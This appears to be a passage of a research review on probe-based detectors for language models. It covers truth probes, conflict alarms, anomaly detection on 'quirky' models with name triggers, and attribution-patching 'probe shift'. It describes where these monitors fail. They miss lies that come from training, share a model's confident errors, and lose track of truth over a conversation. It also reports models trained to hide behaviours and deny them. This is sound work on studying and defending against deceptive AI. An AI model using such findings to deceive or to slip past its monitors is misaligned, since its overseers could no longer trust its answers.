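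Prompt wording also affects the results, though the evidence comes only from Mistral 7B. The standard experiments use one template per dataset. With a mixture of at least ten templates, the average gap recovered across methods fell from 63% to 41%. Most of the loss came from the unsupervised methods. CCS dropped from 67% to −1% and CRC from 59% to 6%, while logistic regression rose from 63% to 70%. Ending every prompt with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" brought the average back to 61%. CCS and CRC transfer more predictably, but that is little use if ordinary variation in wording stops them from finding the truth at all.

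### How many alarms would be right?

A probe that always agrees with the model's output is useless for a conflict alarm, but it might still work for an out-of-range flag, because the magnitude of its log-odds could shift when Bob's name is in the prompt. The out-of-range flag's near-perfect AUROCs on many datasets are therefore weak evidence of how well a conflict alarm would do.

A made-up example shows what to expect from a probe that tracks the truth imperfectly. Of 1,000 true-or-false inputs, 100 are Bob's, and he is wrong on half of them. The model is right on 90% of the other 900. The probe is right on 75% of each group, and its errors are independent of the model's. (An AUROC of 0.79, as in the main transfer experiment, would mean about 72% accuracy if the probe's scores for true and false statements followed normal distributions with equal variance and the threshold lay midway between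 their means.) Because there are only two possible answers, the model and the probe conflict whenever exactly one of them is right.

| Inputs | Number | Expected conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's, answered wrongly | 50 | 37.5 |
| Bob's, answered correctly | 50 | 12.5 |
| Normal, answered correctly | 810 | 202.5 |
| Normal, answered wrongly | 90 | 67.5 |

If the goal is to detect Bob's way of answering, there are 50 true alarms and 270 false ones. About 16% of alarms are true, compared with 10% for inputs picked at random.

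A more accurate probe would raise fewer false alarms but catch no more of Bob's inputs. Bob is right exactly half the time, so any probe whose errors are independent of Bob's will disagree with him half the time. A perfect probe would give 50 true alarms and 90 false ones, all caused by the model's ordinary mistakes. As a yes-or-no detector of Bob's inputs, the 75%-accurate probe has an AUROC of 0.60 and the perfect probe has an AUROC of 0.70.

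The alarm looks better if the goal is to find wrong answers, whichever model gives them. It catches 105 of the 140 wrong answers, and about a third of its alarms are correct. The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a truth probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, of which 55% were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. These figures imply that about four in five rejected answers were wrong, but that the probe rejected only about a third of the wrong answers.

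Independence is a generous assumption. In general,

conflicts = model errors + probe errors − 2 × shared errors

so every error that the probe and the model share removes two conflicts compared with having those errors on separate inputs. Suppose the probe is still right 75% of the time, both on Bob's inputs and on normal ones, but its errors overlap with the model's as much as possible. True alarms then fall from 50 to 25 and false alarms from 270 to 135. The share of true alarms stays the same, but the detector misses three quarters of Bob's inputs instead of half. The worst case is a probe that makes independent errors on normal inputs and copies the output under Bob's name, which would give 270 false alarms and no true ones.

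*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives a reason to expect probes to share a model's errors. Lu sampled answers from four instruction-tuned models and asked each model whether its answer was correct. Lu then fitted a direction to distinguish correct from incorrect answers in one domain and tested it in another, on answers the model had confidently misjudged. In all eight comparisons between mathematics and film trivia, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The test used only confidently misjudged answers, so it doesn't show how often such misjudgments occur, but a probe like this would tend to miss conflicts when a model is confidently wrong.

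### Truth directions on new kinds of input

A conflict alarm also has to detect the truth on statements and tasks outside the trusted set. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that truth probes often transfer well between similar factual statements but are unreliable beyond them.

Bao and colleagues fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on negated versions. In Llama-2-7B, the probes did no better than chance on any topic. They beat chance on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Mallen and colleagues also found that their probes recovered more of the gap in more capable quirky models. But the choice of layer may partly explain the failures in the smaller models. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model. In Llama-3.1-8B, that layer was close to the depth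 where Poulis and colleagues found the model still shifting from a signal that reverses when a statement is negated to one that doesn't.

Probes transfer less well to questions that need more reasoning steps. Poulis and colleagues found that probes fitted to sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and worse again with three. A probe fitted to statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe fitted to the longer lists reached 0.82, so the truth was still partly readable from the model's activations, but along a different direction. The hard questions in the quirky datasets mostly use larger numbers or more obscure facts in the same format, so the fairly small drop in probe performance from easy to hard questions may understate the drop on tasks that take several steps.

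Researchers disagree about how far truth directions differ between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) fitted probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Probes transferred between general-knowledge datasets, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer, and most pairs of directions were far from parallel. A probe fitted on six of the datasets together still did worse on the seventh than one fitted on the seventh itself.

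Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and task-specific truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They did little better than chance, with AUROCs around 0.55, on two kinds of lying: changing an answer to match the user's stated belief, and making false statements at the user's request. A single probe trained on all of these domains did well on each of them.

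These results are compatible because Ying and colleagues included every domain in the joint fit, while Azizian and colleagues left out the domain they tested. A general truth direction may exist, but finding it may require examples of a particular kind of lie, which a trusted set doesn't contain.

One way around this is to create cases in which truth and the expected answer differ. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions. In one test, the model must put its answer to a sum in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. A probe fitted to true and false statements in chat format had an AUROC of 0.105 for correctness on this test. The researchers then built a similar probe but added questions to its training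 data whose instructions required the wrong answer. They wrote in both answers for the model and labeled each as true or false. This probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same test.

It also separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.98 when the model played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This method provides labeled examples where the truth and the expected answer differ, without having to catch a model misbehaving. But it may not remove every confusion. On Gemma 4, an older probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the study's tests for misleading signals, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers appeared under the same character's instructions.

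Lies that come from training may also differ from lies that come from a prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) trained models to hide behaviors that their written reasoning revealed. One model used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, then denied knowing the user's gender. Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65 on the trained lies.

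Cooney and colleagues also warn that a model trained to make a false statement may come to believe it, or may produce it automatically with no internal sign that it is false. In either case, a conflict alarm would have no conflict to detect. The middle-layer results are evidence against this for the quirky models, but training changed few of those models' weights, and they still answer correctly when the prompt names Alice. A model trained to give the same wrong answer in every context might not retain the truth as well.

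### Tests of the alarm itself

No one seems to have published a test of a probe-output conflict alarm on the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues measured how well probes recover the truth when the prompt names Bob and how well an out-of-range flag detects those prompts, but not how often the probe and the answer conflict for each persona. Johnston and colleagues tried many features and scoring rules for detecting inputs that differ from trusted ones, and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

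Two related papers come close to comparing a truth reading with a model's answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a direction that separates questions whose answers a model knows from questions nobody can answer, measured while the model denies knowing. A reading of "knows" conflicts with the denial, but the conflict is about knowledge rather than truth. *Rift* (2026) reports that the rank of a model's activations, a measure of how many independent directions they span, is 2.1 to 2.3 times as high when the model lies about something it knows as when it is mistaken. The experiments included lies set off by a trigger, but the method doesn't compare a truth reading with the answer.

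Four newer models would also allow a direct test. Hollinsworth and colleagues use data from these models, which were trained to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a male first name, an afternoon or evening time, or a formal greeting. A test on either set of models would have to fix the probe's layer and threshold on trusted questions, then count conflicts separately for normal answers, wrong answers under the trigger, and right answers under the trigger.

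## Conflicts between probe and answer in ordinary language models

Unlike quirky models, ordinary language models are not trained to follow a fallible rule, but probes still conflict with their answers. A model asked whether Sting is a police officer may give a high probability to "yes" while a probe on its activations favors "no". Several researchers have compared such conflicts to deception, but the conflicts could also come from an uncertain model, an unsuitable prompt or an error in the probe.

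In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations using two models that are now very old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three datasets. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions from web searches. SciQ has science exam questions, and they kept the right answer and one wrong answer for each. CREAK has true and false statements written by crowdworkers.

They obtained each answer in two ways. For a direct query, they gave the model the question and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers. For the probe, they ran the model on the question together with an answer, then used logistic regression on the last activation vector of the final layer to predict whether the answer was correct. They fitted the probe on each dataset's training questions, including those the model could not answer, which gave it an advantage over a detector that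 learns only from inputs the model gets right.

| Dataset | Model | Direct query | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

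The probe was more accurate in every case, but only slightly on BoolQ. A weighted average of the two probabilities, with weights chosen on 500 separate questions, beat the probe in four of the six cases. This suggests that the model's own probability contains some information about the answer that the probe missed.

### Three kinds of conflict

Liu and colleagues sorted conflicts by how confident each side was:

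- **Confabulation:** the model is confident in a wrong answer, and the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the model is confident in a wrong answer, and the probe is confident in the right one. Liu and colleagues took this label from earlier work and do not mean that the model intends to deceive. A model that knew one thing and chose to say another would show this pattern, but so could a model with no such intention.
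- **Heterogeneity:** the model and the probe do better on different inputs. On some, the probe is confidently right while the model is unsure, and on others it is the other way round.

In most conflicts between the probe and the model's answer, at least one of the two had low confidence. Conflicts where both had high confidence were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors.

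All three definitions depend on the correct answer, but the user of an alarm sees only two probabilities, one from the model and one from the probe. When the model is confident and the probe is unsure, the model could be confabulating, or its answer may draw on information the probe missed. When both are confident and contradict each other, the cause could be "deception" or an error by the probe.

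A conflict between probe and answer may mean little, as the BoolQ results show. For GPT-J, the share of questions where the probe was right and the model wrong was only 0.7 percentage points higher than the share where the reverse was true. If the two conflicted on 20% of questions, for example, the model would be wrong in about 52% of those conflicts. It was wrong on 38% of all questions, so a conflict would be some evidence of an error, but switching to the probe's answer would be little better than chance.

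### Requiring confidence on both sides

Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.95 and the probe gives it 0.45. The two conflict, but the probe's probability is close to 0.5. If the probe is well calibrated, about 45% of the statements it scores this way are true, so the model's answer could easily be right. If the probe's probability were 0.03, only about 3% of such statements would be true.

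A conflict alarm should therefore require both probabilities to be far from 0.5 and on opposite sides of it, for example one above 0.9 and the other below 0.1. Excluding model probabilities near 0.5 loses little, because they are already a warning. Excluding probe probabilities near 0.5 removes the many conflicts in which the probe provides almost no evidence either way. However, the alarm would rarely go off on datasets like BoolQ and SciQ, even though the models made many mistakes there.

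The rule also assumes that answers given a probability of 0.95 are correct about 95% of the time. GPT-J's probes were close to calibrated in this sense on all three datasets. Its direct answers were reasonably well calibrated on SciQ but poorly on BoolQ and CREAK. Liu and colleagues concluded that much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions, rather than from a larger number of confident, correct answers.

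### What the probe learns from its labels

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from many labeled examples, while the model answered without any. On CREAK, the models' accuracy was close to chance, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would change the pattern of conflicts. To make the comparison fairer, they finetuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs. The finetuned model's answers were 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK. On BoolQ, the probe was still 1.7 points more accurate.

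A probe could also learn to solve the task itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes that recovered the correct results of arithmetic problems with over 90% accuracy, in a test meant to include cases where the model answered wrongly. Such a probe might have learned to extract the two numbers from the activations and do the calculation. The researchers think it more likely that the probe cleans up a partial result that the model has already computed. In either case, a conflict between probe and answer would not show that the model had the finished answer and failed to give it.

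Later experiments on factual questions made this explanation less likely. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that wrote free-form answers. They found that how well a probe detected correctness depended heavily on which token it read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the probe works best at "Hartford". On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to the answer itself raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The best score based on output probabilities reached 0.75.

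Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe pick one. This barely improved accuracy when the model was usually right. When the model had no preference for the correct answer, the probe's choice was sometimes 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives, such as taking the most frequent answer. In those cases, the model could produce the right answer and its activations helped to identify it, but the model did not favor that answer when it responded.

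Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, took more care to keep the probe from learning the facts. No person, company or other entity in the training questions appeared in the test questions. For each of about 1,700 questions, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and measured how often the probe scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. They did the same for three scores based on the model's output. One of these, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The probe beat the best output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by a relative 40% on average. The advantage was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, and a smaller test on Qwen3-32B gave 12.5%.

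In one of their examples, Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe gave "BMW" only 0.02 and ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" (0.47) and "Volvo" (0.08), above every wrong one. A conflict alarm with a cutoff of 0.1 would have correctly flagged "BMW", but it would also have rejected "Volvo" despite the perfect ranking.

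Even given these two results, a low reading may just reflect a hard question rather than information the model has about its answer. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded from three models before any answer. A probe on a different model's activations often did as well as one on the model's own. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, so signs of difficulty in one model also predicted errors in another. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

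The model's output and the text of the question may also contain most of what the probe detects. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong error detector from the question, the answer's wording, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples, then added a probe. For Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions, the probe raised AUROC by only 0.004 when the model had to recall identifiers, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Probes alone did well on the recall task, but for Qwen2.5-7B, a detector given only the identifier the model had written reached an AUROC of 0.98. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting correctness. Activations improved accuracy over features of the prompt by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise.

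### When the model's cutoff is in the wrong place

Some conflicts arise because the model's output contains the relevant information but the threshold between the answers is in the wrong place. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and each of the others had one change that made it invalid. The model answered YES every time. A probe tested only on argument structures absent from its training data had an AUROC of 0.964.

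They then examined the log-odds of YES against NO in the model's output:

*m* = **u** · **h**

Here **h** is the final activation vector, and **u** is the difference between the output layer's weights for YES and for NO. If the model must choose one of the two words, it answers YES whenever *m* is above 0. A linear probe has the same form but uses its own weights and constant, usually at an earlier layer. The probe and the answer can conflict because their weights point in different directions, or because 0 is the wrong cutoff for *m*.

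Qwen3-0.6B's errors came mostly from the cutoff. *m* ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was positive for all 1,200 conclusions. The best cutoff, 2.93 (a 95% probability of YES), raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, because it moved the center of the log-odds close to 0.

This is a problem for an alarm that requires both the probe and the answer to be confident. A 95% probability of YES looks confident, but for this model and prompt it was close to neutral. The alarm would be right to flag the wrong answers, but it would be a mistake to treat the flags as a sign of concealment. One remedy is to subtract the prompt's typical log-odds before judging the model's confidence, which has to be done separately for each wording. When Villuri and colleagues took a cutoff from one phrasing and applied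 it to another with a very different offset, accuracy was only 63% to 75%.

Changing the cutoff does not help if the model's answers are reversed. When Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to answer "B" if the conclusion was supported and "A" otherwise, its log-odds had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement of the options. An accurate truth probe would conflict with nearly every answer because the model had swapped the letters.

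With words as labels, the probe's advantage over the output log-odds shrank from 0.076 in AUROC for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter one. A conflict alarm could still be useful. Qwen3-4B answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly, and the probe was right on 63% of those. Since the probe's overall accuracy was 95%, this implies about 82 conflicts, with the model wrong in 52 and the probe wrong in 30. An alarm on every conflict would therefore catch 63% of the model's errors, and 63% of the alarms would be correct, even though fewer than 7% of the model's answers were wrong.

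That is much better than the BoolQ example, but the questions were artificial, and the probe was trained on the same kind of logic problem. A probe cannot help if the model never works out the answer, and the probe's AUROC was only 0.58 on a task about following directions on a grid, where Qwen3-0.6B could not keep track of the longer paths.

On some tasks, the gap between probe and answer persists in larger models. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested models on questions about causes and effects, including in fictional worlds where, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes found the answer supported by the prompt with an accuracy of at least 0.969 in every model tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' yes-or-no answers were about 50 percentage points less accurate. A badly placed cutoff might explain part of this difference. The models may also have answered about the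 real world instead of the fictional one, in which case a conflict would show only that the model had understood the premise but not used it.

The other cause of conflict, a difference in direction, can arise during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows Pythia models as they learn to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. After 512 training steps, a probe on Pythia-6.9B could already distinguish the two kinds of subject, but the model's output could not. The activations separated them along a direction that the output layer did not yet use. In Pythia-1B, applying the fully trained output layer to activations from step 1,000 raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%.

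### Errors the model is confident about

The newer results disagree about how well probes detect confident errors.

The results most favorable to probes come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with output-based scores on four models. The probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.94, while the output-based scores, including P(True) and a measure of how much repeated answers vary in meaning, ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. On standard question sets, the advantage nearly disappeared. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, on a set of common-sense questions and on a set of factual claims, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for a simple classifier on the activations. When a model favors a popular misconception, output-based scores favor it too. On standard questions, the model's errors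 more often come with low confidence, so the output is enough to find them.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found large gains for probes on confident TruthfulQA answers but smaller ones on other datasets. The median gain in AUROC from a logistic regression probe was 0.07 on film reviews, 0.12 on BoolQ and 0.02 on a test of whether one sentence implies another. The models were right on 74% to 83% of the answers they were most confident about, so there was less for a probe to add. The gain on BoolQ still contrasts with the result of Liu and colleagues, who found almost no advantage for probes on that dataset in much older models.

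The TruthfulQA results may be hard to reproduce in a real detector. Cho and colleagues used the dataset's own right and wrong answers rather than answers the model had written. Their probe also learned from other misconceptions labeled as wrong, including ones the model accepts, and a trusted set would lack these examples. A probe fitted on TruthfulQA alone did poorly on the standard question sets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66. Fitting on several datasets raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. Orgad and colleagues likewise found that probes applied to a new task rarely beat the model's own output probabilities.

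In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a more pessimistic picture using answers the models wrote themselves. They divided wrong answers by whether the model relied on what it had learned about the subject of the question. For example, a model may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. To measure this reliance, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and checked how much the model's output changed. They counted an error as driven by an association if the output changed more than it did on average for correct answers.

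In Llama 3 8B, probes reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 on errors that did not involve a strong association, but only 0.58 to 0.69 on errors driven by one, even when they were trained only on correct answers and errors of this second kind. The model retrieves "Chicago" in much the same way whether the question is where Obama studied or where he was born, so its activations are similar in both cases. Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their probes identified questions that led to many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

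This limits what the two-sided confidence rule can achieve. Errors without a strong association tend to come with low output confidence, so the rule would miss many of the errors that probes detect best. Association-driven errors look confident, but on them the probe often makes the same mistake as the model. They are also more common on familiar topics, making up about 29% of Llama's wrong answers on the most popular subjects in Cheang and colleagues' data, compared with about 1% on the least popular. TruthfulQA's misconceptions also seem to be association-driven, yet probes do well on them. This may be because Cho and colleagues' probes read the activations after a complete answer, while Cheang and colleagues' read them before the model had written one.

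A probe that starts out accurate can also begin making the same mistakes as the model during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that during a conversation about chakras, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on questions about them fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general factual questions stayed at 95%. The model's internal direction for factuality reversed on the chakra questions, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones. A probe using that direction would have agreed with the model's wrong answers, so checking for conflicts between probe and answer would have missed them.

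## Probe shift: comparing a probe and the output under the same internal changes

The out-of-range flag scored best on prompts that always named Alice or Bob, so it may have been detecting the name rather than how the model arrived at its answers. EleutherAI built a harder version of the test in 2024, and Johnston and colleagues reused it in their 2025 paper. The all-layer probe detector did worse on this version, so the researchers tried other features, including probe shift, which estimates how changes inside the network would affect both a probe and the model's output.

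### The test with varied names

The harder test replaces Alice and Bob with 16 names each. All 32 appear in the finetuning data, but the detector's trusted set uses only four of the Alice-like names, and none of those four appear in its test set. A detector that reacted only to names missing from the trusted set would score both groups alike and have an AUROC of 0.5.

Using four trusted names also widens the normal range. Suppose some combination of probe readings has a variance of 0.1 when every trusted prompt names Alice, and that differences between four names add 0.3. If a new name moves this combination by 1, its Mahalanobis distance is 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.2 with one trusted name and 1/√0.4 ≈ 1.6 with four.

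The all-layer probe detector did significantly worse when the names in the prompts varied, although EleutherAI had expected it to cope well because a good probe should ignore the name. Distances computed directly from the activations also did worse. Johnston and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations with both the original and varied names. Varying the names improved the scores only on modular addition, and made them much worse on many tasks.

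The earlier average AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 probably overstate how well probe readings reveal the way a model reaches its answers, because some of that performance seems to have come from the name.

It is hard to say how much, because the finetuned model changed along with the test. A model trained to sort 32 names into two groups may learn Bob's rule less firmly than a model trained on two names, and a weaker anomaly is harder to detect. A cleaner comparison would use one model trained on all 32 names and change only which names appear in the detector's trusted and test sets.

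The harder test doesn't remove every shortcut either. The model saw the test names during finetuning, so its activations may encode that a name is Bob-like even when that distinction hardly affects the answer. On modular addition, Mistral 7B barely learned to answer differently for the two groups, yet activation distances still separated the groups almost perfectly.

Results from the two-name version now need to be read with more caution. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.0 on quirky addition for a detector that makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the losses on new and trusted inputs rise and fall together. The prompts named only Alice and Bob, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The method can therefore separate the two personas, but we can't tell from this result whether it would still work with unfamiliar names or harder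 questions.

### How probe shift works

Probe shift estimates how a probe's reading and the model's answer would each change if part of the network had produced a different activation. A conflict alarm compares the reading with the answer only once, on the input as given.

The parts in question are attention heads, the components of a transformer layer that move information between tokens. Mistral 7B has 32 in each layer. The method has five steps:

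1. Fit a linear probe at some layer to predict the model's output on trusted inputs.
2. For a new input, estimate how the model's output would change if one head in an earlier layer produced its average activation instead of its actual one.
3. Estimate how the same replacement would change the probe's reading.
4. Turn the estimates into a feature for that head, and repeat for every other head in the earlier layers.
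5. Compare the resulting list of features with the lists from trusted inputs, using Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor (LOF).

Probe shift doesn't need a truth probe, because its probe predicts the model's output. It flags a difference between the probe and the output only when that difference is unusual compared with those seen on trusted inputs.

A probe that comes after 16 layers of attention would have 16 × 32 = 512 features. Measuring each effect directly would mean running the model again for every head, which is known as activation patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a cheaper estimate that treats the network as if it were linear near its current activations. If head *h* has activation **a**ₕ on this input and average activation **ā**ₕ, the estimated effect of the replacement on an output score *g* is

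Δ*g* ≈ (**ā**ₕ − **a**ₕ) · ∂*g*/∂**a**ₕ

In this case, *g* is the model's log-odds of "Yes" against "No". The gradient ∂*g*/∂**a**ₕ measures how sensitive *g* is to each number in the head's activation. One backward pass through the network, the same procedure used in training, computes the gradients for every head at once. Replacing *g* with the probe's reading *s* gives the estimated effect on the probe, Δ*s*. This takes one more backward pass per probe.

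Nanda estimated that for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head separately at every token.

### Two descriptions of the feature

EleutherAI describes the feature as the difference between the two estimated effects, Δ*g* − Δ*s*. Johnston and colleagues describe it as how much less accurate the probe can become when someone intervenes in the network, which would be a different measure.

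The gap between the effects tests whether the probe and the output still depend on the earlier heads in the same relative way as they do for trusted inputs, so it would detect a change in how the later layers turn the probed information into an answer. The loss of accuracy tests how much the probe itself relies on each head. It would detect a change in how information reaches the probe, but not a later change.

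The table gives made-up effects of replacing one head. In each case the model and the probe both favor "Yes", so the probe becomes less accurate when its reading falls.

| Case | Effect on output | Effect on probe | Gap | What is unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Alice question | −2.0 | −1.8 | −0.2 | Nothing |
| Bob's rule acts after the probe | −0.3 | −1.8 | +1.5 | The gap |
| Bob's rule acts before the probe | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | The probe's loss of accuracy |

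If Bob's rule acts after the probe, the probe depends on the head just as it would for Alice, but the output hardly depends on it, so only the gap shows the rule's effect. If the rule acts before the probe, the output and the probe both depend less on the head and the gap stays normal, so the effect shows only in the loss of accuracy. With hundreds of heads, a real change would probably affect both measures to some extent.

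An EleutherAI experiment suggests that changes in late layers matter in these models. It estimated the effect of replacing internal values from a prompt naming Alice with those from the same prompt naming Bob. For several datasets, a connection between layers 30 and 31 of Mistral 7B's 32 layers appeared to play a large role in switching between the two behaviors. A probe in the middle layers comes before that connection, so the switch could show up in the gap while the probe's loss of accuracy stayed normal. Patching attention heads alone would not have located the connection because it runs between the layers' feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The experiment needs known examples of Bob's behavior, so it could not serve as a detector.

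The two descriptions may refer to the same calculation. With LOF scoring, the all-layer results in the update and the paper are identical on several tasks, including hemisphere, sentiment and squaring, and the averages differ by only 0.001. The scores therefore can't show which version of the feature works better.

### How good the estimates are

The linear estimate is exact only if the model's output changes in proportion to the head's activation. Nanda found it decent for small pieces such as the output of one attention head, which is where probe shift uses it, but bad for the whole residual stream.

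Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where the error comes from. If replacing an activation changes it by **δ**, then

true effect − estimated effect = ½ **δ**ᵀ**Hδ** + smaller terms

where **H** is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. Doubling the change doubles the linear estimate but quadruples this error term. The curvature comes mostly from the way the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than from the component that was replaced.

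In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, they measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects across heads. This error was about 20% on each of two tasks, identifying which of two people receives an object and comparing numbers, but 53% on factual questions. The changes they made differed from those in probe shift, so these figures are only a rough guide to its accuracy.

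Setting activations to an average is closer to the changes probe shift uses. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares the linear estimates for Llama-3.1-70B with the measured effects of setting one head at a time to an average activation. The estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.983, and the 20 heads with the largest estimated effects included 95% of the true top 20. The correlation between the two rankings of all heads was only 0.60, so the estimates were much less reliable for ranking all the heads than for finding the most important ones.

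This could be a problem for Mahalanobis scoring, which divides by the variance on trusted inputs, so a head with tiny effects can influence the score as much as a head with large ones. The score may then depend partly on features that are mostly approximation error.

Errors in both estimates could also affect the gap between output and probe. A replacement passes through every remaining layer to reach the output, but through fewer layers to reach the probe, so the errors will often differ and subtracting one effect from the other won't cancel them.

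A detector can tolerate some errors that would make an explanation of the network wrong. If the linear formula always makes one head's effect look 30% too large, the trusted features contain the same distortion and the comparison is still fair. Errors matter when they vary enough between ordinary inputs to hide a real difference, or when they grow on hard questions and cause false alarms. The published scores measure the performance of the whole procedure, including these errors, but nobody seems to have compared them with scores based on exact patching.

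### Average scores on Mistral 7B

The table shows average AUROCs from the 2024 update and the 2025 paper, with scores combined across layers where available. "Head effects" are the same patching estimates for the model's output alone.

| Features and scoring rule | 2024 update | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Probe shift, LOF | 0.853 | 0.852 |
| Probe shift, Mahalanobis | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Head effects, LOF | 0.849 | 0.850 |
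| Head effects, Mahalanobis | 0.805 | 0.827 |
| Activations, LOF | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.871 | 0.816 |

In the paper, probe shift with LOF has the highest average of any online detector on Mistral 7B. In the update, the Mahalanobis distance on activations beats it. The difference comes almost entirely from the Mahalanobis detector, whose average fell from 0.871 in the update to 0.816 in the paper, while probe shift barely changed. The update's results by task include a score combined across layers for the Mahalanobis detector, but the paper's tables leave that entry blank, so the two versions may have combined the layers differently.

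The averages also cover different tasks. Probe shift has results for ten tasks, but the activation detectors have none for squaring, where probe shift with LOF scored 0.976. Over the nine tasks with results for both, the paper's figures give an average of 0.838 for probe shift with LOF and 0.846 for activations with LOF, which reverses probe shift's small lead. The 0.008 gap means little, because a change of 0.1 on a single task would move a nine-task average by 0.011.

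The comparison with head effects is fairer, because those averages cover the same ten tasks as probe shift. Adding the probe raised the average by only 0.004 in the update and 0.002 in the paper with LOF, and by 0.043 and 0.019 with Mahalanobis distance. The effects on the model's output therefore already contained most of the useful information, and the probe mainly helped with Mahalanobis distance, which made poorer use of those effects.

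EleutherAI concluded that none of its methods based on attribution patching consistently beat detectors that use only activations. All the methods in the table did much better than a probe trained on common misconceptions, which averaged 0.642. But scores varied widely between tasks, with some near 1 and others below 0.5, and the averages come from a single model. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, detection was much worse on Llama 3.1 8B for every non-arithmetic task.

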